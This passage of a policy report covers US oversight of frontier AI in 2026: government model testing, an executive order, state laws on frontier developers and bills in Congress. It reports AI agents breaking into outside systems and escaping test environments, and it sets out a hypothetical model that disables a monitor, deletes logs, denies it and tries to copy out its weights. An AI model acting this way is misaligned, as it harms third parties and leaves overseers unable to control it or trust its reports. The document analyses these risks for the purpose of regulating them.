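The hijacking result is useful to any company choosing a model for its agents, and anyone can check it because DeepSeek's weights are free to download. But the evaluation also had a commercial purpose, since it covered cost and adoption, which matter much more for selling American AI abroad than for safety. Trump's AI Action Plan had called for evaluations of foreign models, and CAISI's later public reports also evaluated Chinese models, using American ones for comparison. In one of them, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the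 time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. These reports show how far China is behind but leave out what the centre found when it tested unreleased American models.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment just 22 days later, on 8 July. The model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older. CAISI considered it probably the best at hacking among models with downloadable weights, though still well below the strongest closed American models. If the gap in hacking ability is typical, defenders have about four months after the release of a new American model before anyone can download one that is equally good at hacking.

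### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it is about cyber defence. Within 30 days, federal agencies had to strengthen their own network defences, and the Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for software weaknesses, checks those that members find, and decides which repairs should go out first. The order also promotes better security tools for organisations that can't afford much protection, such as rural hospitals and community banks.

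The testing of models comes in section 3, which gave agencies 60 days:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian networks, develop classified benchmarks of hacking ability.
2. They set a threshold, and the director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model that is still under development is covered.
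4. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
5. The government and the developer together choose those partners, who can use the model to find weaknesses in important systems before the public gets it.

The period of access therefore ends when the developer releases the model to selected organisations, which may be some time before the public launch. Earlier drafts of the order set a longer period, reportedly 90 days. The final order sets only a maximum of 30 days, so a developer who hands over a model one day in advance still counts as taking part. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2. At that speed, testers given the full 30 days would have eight left to report a problem to the developer and check the repair. With 90 days, they could have tested the repaired model as thoroughly as the original.

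The order covers only hacking. A model that was excellent at designing toxins but mediocre at breaking into computers would not be covered, and the government would have to rely on CAISI's separate agreements to test it. The Commerce Department has only a minor role, as the three leading agencies consult it through the director of NIST. The order does not mention CAISI.

Trump also ruled out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. That prevents officials from gradually turning the framework into an approval system like the FDA's, though Congress could still pass a law that requires approval.

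Biden and Trump both wanted the government to know about a dangerous model early, although the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents Trump's order as continuing a policy that began with the removal of Biden's "overreaching and harmful" rules. Biden required companies to report, but not to hand over a model. Under Trump's order, companies can hand one over to testers who are better qualified to assess this particular risk, but they don't have to tell the government that the model exists.

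### Break-ins during the summer

On 19 June, 17 days after Trump signed the order, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the Australian Medicare portal. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a cybersecurity evaluation and attacked Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their systems had breached other companies, and Meta reported an incident of its own in August. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had by September described four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

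Australia learned of the Medicare breach on 10 September, almost 12 weeks after it happened. Information Age reported that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June.

The June order would have done little about these incidents. A hacking benchmark measures whether a model can break into a system when told to, but these models broke into systems that nobody had told them to attack. Testers would also have to watch what a model does when breaking in is a convenient way to finish some other job. And an examination shortly before release comes too late for a model that escapes during internal testing.

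The government could still have learned from the incidents if developers had been required to report them, but the order includes no such requirement. When a company notices an incident at once, a confidential report within a few days would let officials warn other developers whose test environments have the same weakness.

### A framework that nobody could read

In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed what was still unclear about the testing plan: how the review would work, what would count as a frontier model, and whether taking part was really voluntary. The administration met its deadline of 1 August, but these details did not become public. On 3 August an official announced that the tests were final but did not explain what they would measure or how the government would report the results, according to *US finalizes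 voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026). The White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the tests the next day.

*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reported that the administration also withheld the framework itself and the date companies would start using it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) added that the administration would not disclose who had seen the text. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

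The government has good reason to keep the benchmarks secret, because they may include weaknesses in real software and a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them to stay below the threshold. That reason does not apply to the rest of the framework. Knowing which companies take part, how many days of access they give, or what happens after a worrying result would not help hackers, but voters and investors need those facts to tell whether a developer refused. China also keeps its officials' test questions secret, but it has published the procedure and the pass marks for companies' own tests.

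Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, emphasises that the government invites developers to take part but does not compel them. In practice the difference may be small for a company that sells to federal agencies or wants the president's goodwill. The request in September that OpenAI and Anthropic hold back new models from British testers had no published legal basis either, yet the testers went 17 days without them. Such informal pressure works quickly, but it leaves companies with no rule to appeal to and the public with no record of what officials asked for.

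### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

| Layer | Who does it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | The teams that train and run the models | Monitor abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking into systems |
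| Internal check | A separate team in the company | Confirm that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems |
| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls from outside |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors | Receive reports from all the others and make sure that the company acts on them |

Banks organise risk control in much the same way. The arrangement addresses a weakness of voluntary commitments, where the people who promised to be careful are often also under pressure to launch. An auditor who reports directly to the board can bypass them. The clause on hacking is a direct response to the summer's break-ins and is more specific than most of what companies promised in Seoul in 2024.

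The accord creates no legal duty, and no public body has the job of checking that companies keep to it. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. More than a month later, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The signatories left open the possibility of some measures eventually becoming law. They also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and the Commerce Department's testing centre could usefully attend those meetings.

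### "Super intelligence" and a new task force

The same day, Trump signed an order titled *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). CAISI accordingly became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new term covers all AI, including the Small Business Administration's fraud model. In 2016, White House officials used nearly the same word for hypothetical machines far beyond human ability, which makes it harder to compare government documents from the two periods.

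On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton leads the force and that it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the Office of Personnel Management. None of the members named in that report works for the Commerce Department.

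The force is to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. It has 120 days to report, so its report is due in early 2027. Trump has separately asked his council of science advisers for a report on the risks. The force can bring together agencies that seldom talk to each other, but the president can't give it powers over companies beyond those the agencies already have. Its most useful product might be a list of those powers and the gaps between them. Trump's 2019 order was supposed to produce such a list but mostly did not.

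### A centre on $10 million a year

While the White House was adding new bodies, the existing one, the Commerce Department's centre, was short of money. ABC News reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart spends. If each expert costs $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. It is also less than the roughly $14 million it costs to rent chips for a single training run at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

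The centre has also lost two directors. The government hired one in April 2026 and dismissed him within days. The next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since done the job in addition to his own. Developers will share a secret model more readily with people they know and expect to deal with again, so this turnover probably harms the centre more than it would an ordinary office.

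The centre then stopped publishing its evaluations, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By then OpenAI had called on policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that at least one of the companies it tests finds it useful. But the centre is also easy for a company to support, because it can't fine anyone or delay a release.

The halt in publication matters even if testing continues as before, because the results would go only to the developer and a few officials. Published evaluations let other researchers find mistakes in the method, help buyers choose between models, and show Congress some of what it is funding. The 21-page report on GLM-5.2, for example, had appendices on its benchmarks and methods that a university group could check.

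### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites a report by The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November ABC News described the arrangement as informal, citing two former officials.

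Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. The danger is greatest when an American model whose launch the president wants to celebrate does badly in a test, because a tester who reports to the White House would have to give the result to the people with most reason to dislike it. No statute establishes the centre, so it has little protection against interference, though several bills in Congress would establish it in law.

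Others expect, with some reason, that the centre will gain prominence and perhaps money. The June order gave the decisive role to the NSA and barely involved the Commerce Department, so a testing centre that stayed there might have produced excellent reports that nobody with power read. The British institute also works close to the centre of government, and an adviser to the prime minister helps to lead it. It has still published results that embarrassed developers and an account of its own agent's misbehaviour.

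The record so far gives more support to the critics. The centre's reports have stopped, and in November the extra money was still only hoped for. This evidence alone doesn't show that the White House caused the halt, since the centre still completed and published its GLM-5.2 assessment after Kratsios and Cairncross had become involved. Outsiders could test the two readings by watching what the centre publishes. If it has gained influence without losing independence, it should start publishing again, and some of its reports should contain unwelcome findings about American models.

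### What government cryptographers could do

The US government was much better prepared for a problem that AI companies brought to it at the end of 2026. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the government before the announcement. They named no algorithms, kept their methods secret and saw no immediate threat to the public.

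On 2 December the NSA had already urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand attack by quantum computers. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. The companies said the newer American standards were not affected.

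On 30 November Anthropic published work by an internal Claude model on lattices, the mathematical structures on which several post-quantum methods rely. One paper described a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. NIST assessed the results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. A panel of outside cryptographers also concluded that the attack did not break them.

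The government could respond within days because it had employed people with the right knowledge for decades. NIST began an open competition for post-quantum cryptographic methods in 2016, invited researchers everywhere to attack the candidates, and issued its first standards in 2024. In 2022, two researchers in Belgium broke one candidate, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, before anyone depended on it. So when the companies found weaknesses in the older methods, a replacement was ready. No company had much reason to pay for eight years of this work, since everyone can use the result for free.

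OpenAI and Anthropic could also show a public body findings that, as rivals, they would not readily show each other, such as a secret way to break widely used encryption. Government experts could judge how serious the finding was, warn the people responsible for military networks, and brief an ally without telling potential attackers what to look for.

The testing centre belongs to the same institute that wrote those standards, but it has had only three years and $10 million a year to build up comparable knowledge of AI, and has been renamed twice in that time. The cryptographers depended on the companies for the discovery itself. The June order did not require Anthropic or OpenAI to tell the government what their unreleased models had found.

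## US state laws on frontier developers and the bills in Congress

Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of frontier models to tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York and Illinois will require the same from 1 January 2027. No federal law requires this. The three states also make the largest developers publish a safety plan and follow it, but none of them lets officials block a model because it is dangerous. Members of Congress have proposed several federal rules, some of which would override the state laws, but Congress had passed none of them by early December 2026.

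### What the governors took out

California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, follows their report and relies mostly on disclosure. In its analysis, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called an earlier version of SB 53 "very light-touch", although that version required outside audits from 2030 and covered companies with too little revenue to fall under the final law.

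New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that they determined created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Fines would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Maginative's *NY Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Targeting Frontier AI Risks*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million and $3 million.

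The ban was weaker than it sounds, since the developer would have judged its own model. But it would have prohibited a company from releasing a model it considered too dangerous, which the final law doesn't do.

Illinois revived one of the lost measures by requiring independent safety audits of frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, is the first in any state to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

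### The three laws side by side

The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's revoked order. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained or started to train such a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that only a handful of models exceed the threshold today, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A capable model can stay far below the threshold, as DeepSeek-V3 did with about a thirtieth of that compute.

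Every frontier developer has to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they decide whether a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards they then apply, how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and how they review all this before a release. They must also send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, by default every three months. Neither Tutt's proposal nor China's filing system would cover such models.

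"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
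|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
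| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Who pays for the office's work | The state | Large developers | Large developers |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation |
| Who can sue for the fine | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

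The penalty clauses apply only to large developers. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue has to report incidents, but it can't be fined under those clauses for failing to.

California and Illinois also protect employees who report dangers to the authorities. The final RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, so staff in New York must rely on general employment law.

A large developer breaks all three laws if it doesn't follow its own framework. This makes its published promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to keep them vague. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, whereas the California and Illinois laws require it to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's stricter wording gives the state's attorney general a better argument against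 a vague framework. A company can change its framework at any time, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

Illinois will require outside audits of developers. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the bill's first chamber passed, the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor sees the unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and describes any material departure from the law's requirements. The developer then has 30 days to publish the report with redactions. However, the auditor checks whether the company followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. A developer could get a clean report if it set the threshold for calling a model dangerous so high that none of its models reached it.

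Two more New York bills address that weakness. *S 10456* (LegiList, 2026), which was in committee in May 2026, would have the new office set minimum standards for the frameworks. The other bill, in the New York State Senate, would have the office accredit outside verifiers.

Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws amount to one system. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an emerging patchwork of state rules, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common template. The second description is more accurate for frontier developers, because a company could meet most of the requirements of all three laws by writing one framework to New York's standard and reporting every incident within 72 hours. Its main extra work would be the Illinois audit and two registrations.

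### One incident in three states

Suppose a large developer uses an unreleased frontier model to maintain its own software. On Monday 1 March 2027 an engineer notices gaps in the activity log. By 9 am on Wednesday the security team has established that the model switched off a monitor, deleted the log entries that showed this, and denied it when asked. The model had also tried to copy its weights to an outside server, but nobody has been hurt.

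The company first has to decide whether this is a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds don't apply, because they require death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The attempt to copy the weights makes the increased risk fairly easy to show. If the model had only deleted log entries, the company might reasonably have decided that it didn't have to report them.

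In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start when the company has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If that happens at 9 am on Wednesday, its reports are due by 9 am on Saturday 6 March. The company must send one report to New York's financial services department and two in Illinois, one to the state's emergency agency and one to its attorney general. California's report is due by 18 March, 15 days after discovery.

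The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The offices must review it and can pass it on to other authorities, but the reporting sections give them no power to examine the model. They must therefore rely on the developer's account, as NHTSA did after the Cruise crash.

If the company reports nothing and all three attorneys general find out, it might pay $3 million for three first violations. That is 0.6 per cent of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. A company worried about its reputation could decide that silence is worth the risk, though the law would protect an employee in California or Illinois who reported it.

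Incident reports are exempt from public-records laws, so the public would have to wait for the states' annual summaries, which would not name companies. California and New York would cover the incident in summaries due on 1 January 2028, and Illinois in one due a year later.

If the same model reached a hospital's network and a patient was injured because a machine stopped working, that would be a loss of control that causes bodily injury, and nobody would have to show a catastrophic risk. If more patients were in imminent danger, the company would have to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

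The incidents of summer 2026 fit these definitions poorly. The break-ins at Medicare and Hugging Face seem to have injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. Neither was clearly reportable under SB 53 unless the developer also found that a model had deceived it in a way that raised the risk of catastrophe. A state that wants early warnings should also require reports when a model enters an outside system without permission, even if nobody is hurt.

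### SB 53's first eleven months

The most visible results of SB 53 are the frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have published. Most of these companies had similar documents before the law, and New York's legislators wrote in the RAISE Act that the major developers had already made such documents an industry practice. SB 53 mainly added the risk of a fine for developers that depart from their frameworks.

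In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as a high cybersecurity risk, without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also work alone for long periods. Because SB 53 had taken effect, the dispute was a matter for the attorney general and not only one of company policy. The attorney general has not publicly announced a case over it or a fine against any developer.

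Developers and members of the public file incident reports through a confidential portal, which the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page of the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) links to. The number of reports is not yet public, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first official summary as due on 1 January 2027. The state has apparently not published how many staff handle the reports either, so it is unclear whether any of them could tell a serious case of model deception from a software fault.

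Even a count will be hard to interpret, because if Cal OES reports no incidents, that could mean developers had none, interpreted the definition narrowly, or did not report the ones they had. The office could help by also stating how many quarterly summaries it received and how many people read them.

New York may have an easier start. Its financial services department has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents within 72 hours since 2017, so it knows how to handle urgent, confidential reports. It will also charge large developers for the new office. If the office cost $10 million a year, as much as the federal testing centre, and five developers split that equally, each would pay $2 million a year. Developers that do not register face a fine of $1,000 a day, and the office will publish a list of registered developers, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section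 1428* (2026).

### Federal pressure on the states

The House and President Trump have both tried to stop states from regulating AI. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list laws it considered burdensome. The order also threatened to withhold from states some of the money in a $42 billion broadband programme.

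An executive order can't override a state law by itself. SB 53 came into force on schedule, three weeks after Trump signed the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month as the order, and Illinois followed in July.

One argument the order gave the task force was that state AI laws interfere with commerce between states. In 2023, however, the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, even though nearly all of that pork came from farms outside the state. A disclosure law for companies that do business in the state looks easier to defend than that ban. The threat to broadband money might work better against a poorer state than against California or New York.

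### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward four main proposals for frontier models in 2026:

| Proposal | Stage | Who would act | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, 4 June | State attorneys general would keep the authority to enforce its standards | Fines of up to $1 million a day |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Introduced 23 July; sent to two House committees | An under secretary of commerce | Set minimum requirements for frameworks and license outside verifiers |
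| Senate leaders' draft | Under negotiation; no text by mid-September | Negotiators disagree about who should test | Block the release of an unsafe model |
| Cantwell's framework | Six principles, 7 October; no bill text | NIST, with government and outside testers | Set standards and test models continuously |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted the Great American AI Act with four colleagues from both parties. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes duties very close to those in state laws, with the same revenue threshold and the same definition of catastrophic risk. But a developer that broke the draft's rules for 30 days could owe $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

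The draft would also override, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. Trahan's office says in a document that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and it presents auditing and whistleblower protection as federal standards. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it.

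The same six members introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes duties that grow with the size of the developer. Large developers would publish a framework and report incidents, and state attorneys general could ask to receive the reports. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed verifier to continually assess their governance, monitoring and safeguards. The under secretary could adjust the threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation, so Congress would not have to amend the statute each time training got cheaper.

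In the Illinois audits, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, who has a reason to be lenient in order to be hired again. Licensing addresses this because the risk of losing a federal licence gives the auditor a reason to be strict. Congress reached a similar conclusion about financial auditors after the energy company Enron collapsed, and in 2002 created a board to inspect them.

The Senate proposal is the only one of the four that is known to let the federal government block a model's release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cites a Reuters report based on aides and others close to the talks between John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a senior Democrat. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing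 catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

A court would want evidence that the model was dangerous, so this power would be of little use without good testers. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts, while Cruz has spoken of "independent judges". Like other checks at release, the power would come too late for models that escape during internal testing, though the duty of care might apply earlier.

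Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, is not part of those talks. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that she would have NIST write standards covering loss of control and agents that escape from test environments. Government experts might test whether models can help with nuclear or biological weapons, and outside groups might test for deception. Independent auditors would check whether companies met the standards. Developers would have to report incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement", in which a model improves itself or other models without human instruction. An aide said later talks would settle the penalties, which might be civil or criminal.

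The House plans from November would set a federal minimum and let states keep stronger laws, so Illinois could continue to require audits even if Congress did not.

None of these proposals has a settled budget. Congress usually creates an office in one law and funds it in another, so it can create an office without funding it. An under secretary who took over the Commerce Department's small testing centre would need far more money to license developers. New York and Illinois avoid a yearly argument over funding by charging developers, and Congress could do the same.

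The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act would then have to introduce it again.

### OpenAI's blueprint

On 2 June 2026, two days before the House draft appeared, OpenAI published its own plan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI is an interested party because it would be subject to the rules it recommends. It calls for "reverse federalism", in which Congress adopts what the states have tried and then overrides state laws on the same risks. It accepts annual audits, whistleblower protection and enforceable penalties, and says liability rules should not give companies blanket protection.

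OpenAI also wants the Commerce Department's centre to have a permanent legal basis, proper funding and faster ways to hire experts. Once the centre had the capacity, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not delay or block a launch. If it couldn't finish an evaluation in time because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could still release the model.

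That last rule is understandable, because a company shouldn't have to wait indefinitely for an underfunded office. But it also leaves developers freer when Congress gives the testers less money. A fairer rule might allow one short extension when testers have already found something serious.

The plan's incident reporting is also narrower than the state laws', since it covers only incidents "involving deployed models". The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins both came from internal use, so it is unclear whether either would have counted. The state laws include incidents from internal use, so a federal law that copied OpenAI's wording and overrode the states would leave officials with less information than California already requires.

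### One national rule or several state ones

One argument for a national rule is that a developer releases the same model in every state, and an attack that uses it could happen in any of them. The federal government also has classified information and weapons expertise that a state emergency office lacks. Crowell & Moring observe that the three state laws in practice apply to any major developer in the world, because people in those states can use its models. So California's legislature effectively writes rules for voters in Texas or Ohio, who have no say in them.

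Defenders of the state laws reply that no national rule exists to replace them. Hochul said that New York was "creating a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states" while the federal government lagged behind, according to Government Technology. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. Brad Carson, head of the AI safety advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the Great American AI Act would turn the present floor under state laws into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI wants any national standard to "protect at least as much as it preempts".

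Steinhauser's test is good because it applies to the text of a bill rather than to the principle of preemption. The House draft does better than the states on fines, but it does worse if preemption begins at once and the federal duties depend on regulations that take years to write. Preemption could also set states back more than three years, because a state office that loses its powers will lose its staff and have to start again when the ban ends.

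The three state laws are nearly identical, so the usual argument that states should be free to test different policies is only partly convincing here. The main exception is the audit that Illinois requires. If Congress overrode the state laws in 2027 without requiring audits itself, the Illinois requirement would end before the first audit, due in 2028, could show whether auditors find anything that companies had missed.

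The state laws contain a better way to make room for a federal rule, which is to let developers comply by following the federal rule once it is ready. In New York, the office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that follows it satisfies New York's duty to report incidents and only has to send the state a copy. SB 53 has a similar clause. Illinois would accept a federal substitute for its whole act, but only if the substitute also requires equivalent audits. No federal document seems to qualify yet, since Trump's June order doesn't require developers to report incidents.

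### Radical optionality

In *Radical Optionality*, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments first build the capacity to regulate advanced AI, and regulate heavily only if that proves necessary. They reject leaving safety to the market, which tends to neglect harm to outsiders. They also reject imposing strict rules now, which might target the wrong risks and drive development abroad.

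The argument depends on five assumptions. AI that transforms society as much as the Industrial Revolution did may arrive within about ten years. Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks. Nobody knows how it will develop or how best to govern it. It will eventually need some regulation because it affects national security. Finally, competent institutions take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty will start too late. The argument depends most on this last assumption, which is supported by NIST's long preparation for post-quantum cryptography.

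Winter and Bullock would have governments do the following as soon as possible:

- require developers to report on their models, and learn to handle the information securely
- protect employees who report dangers
- share what they learn with close allies
- let regulators update legal definitions without a new statute
- build the capacity to test models before release, through both voluntary and mandatory programmes
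- write voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft.

The state laws already do some of this, but mostly the part that requires little of the government. SB 53 requires reports to the state and protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't guarantee that a qualified person reads the reports. The states also wrote the threshold of 10^26 operations into their statutes. If the projection of 200 models by 2030 is right, offices designed for a handful of developers may have to deal with dozens.

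Winter and Bullock expect their measures to place only negligible burdens on companies, with taxpayers bearing the cost. That is plausible for whistleblower protection but much less so for mandatory testing, because a developer that releases a model every few months would notice a month's delay. Winter and Bullock also argue that, with so much at stake, almost anything that slightly improves the odds is worth doing. Taken literally, this would also justify the strict precautions they reject.

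People who want binding rules immediately have a more practical objection, that the plan doesn't specify when preparation should end. A government could keep building capacity and treat each new model as another reason to wait. Legislators could reduce that danger by setting triggers in advance, such as making testing mandatory once a model completes a certain kind of cyberattack without help. People who distrust regulators have the opposite worry, that an agency with staff and powers will find reasons to use them. Critics of Calo's robotics commission said the same in 2014.

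Neither objection justifies underfunding the testers, since officials need people who understand the models whether or not they regulate them. OpenAI, Cantwell and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act therefore come closest to agreeing on Winter and Bullock's first step. It is also fairly cheap, because giving the Commerce Department's centre as much as Britain spends on its institute would cost about $70 million more a year.
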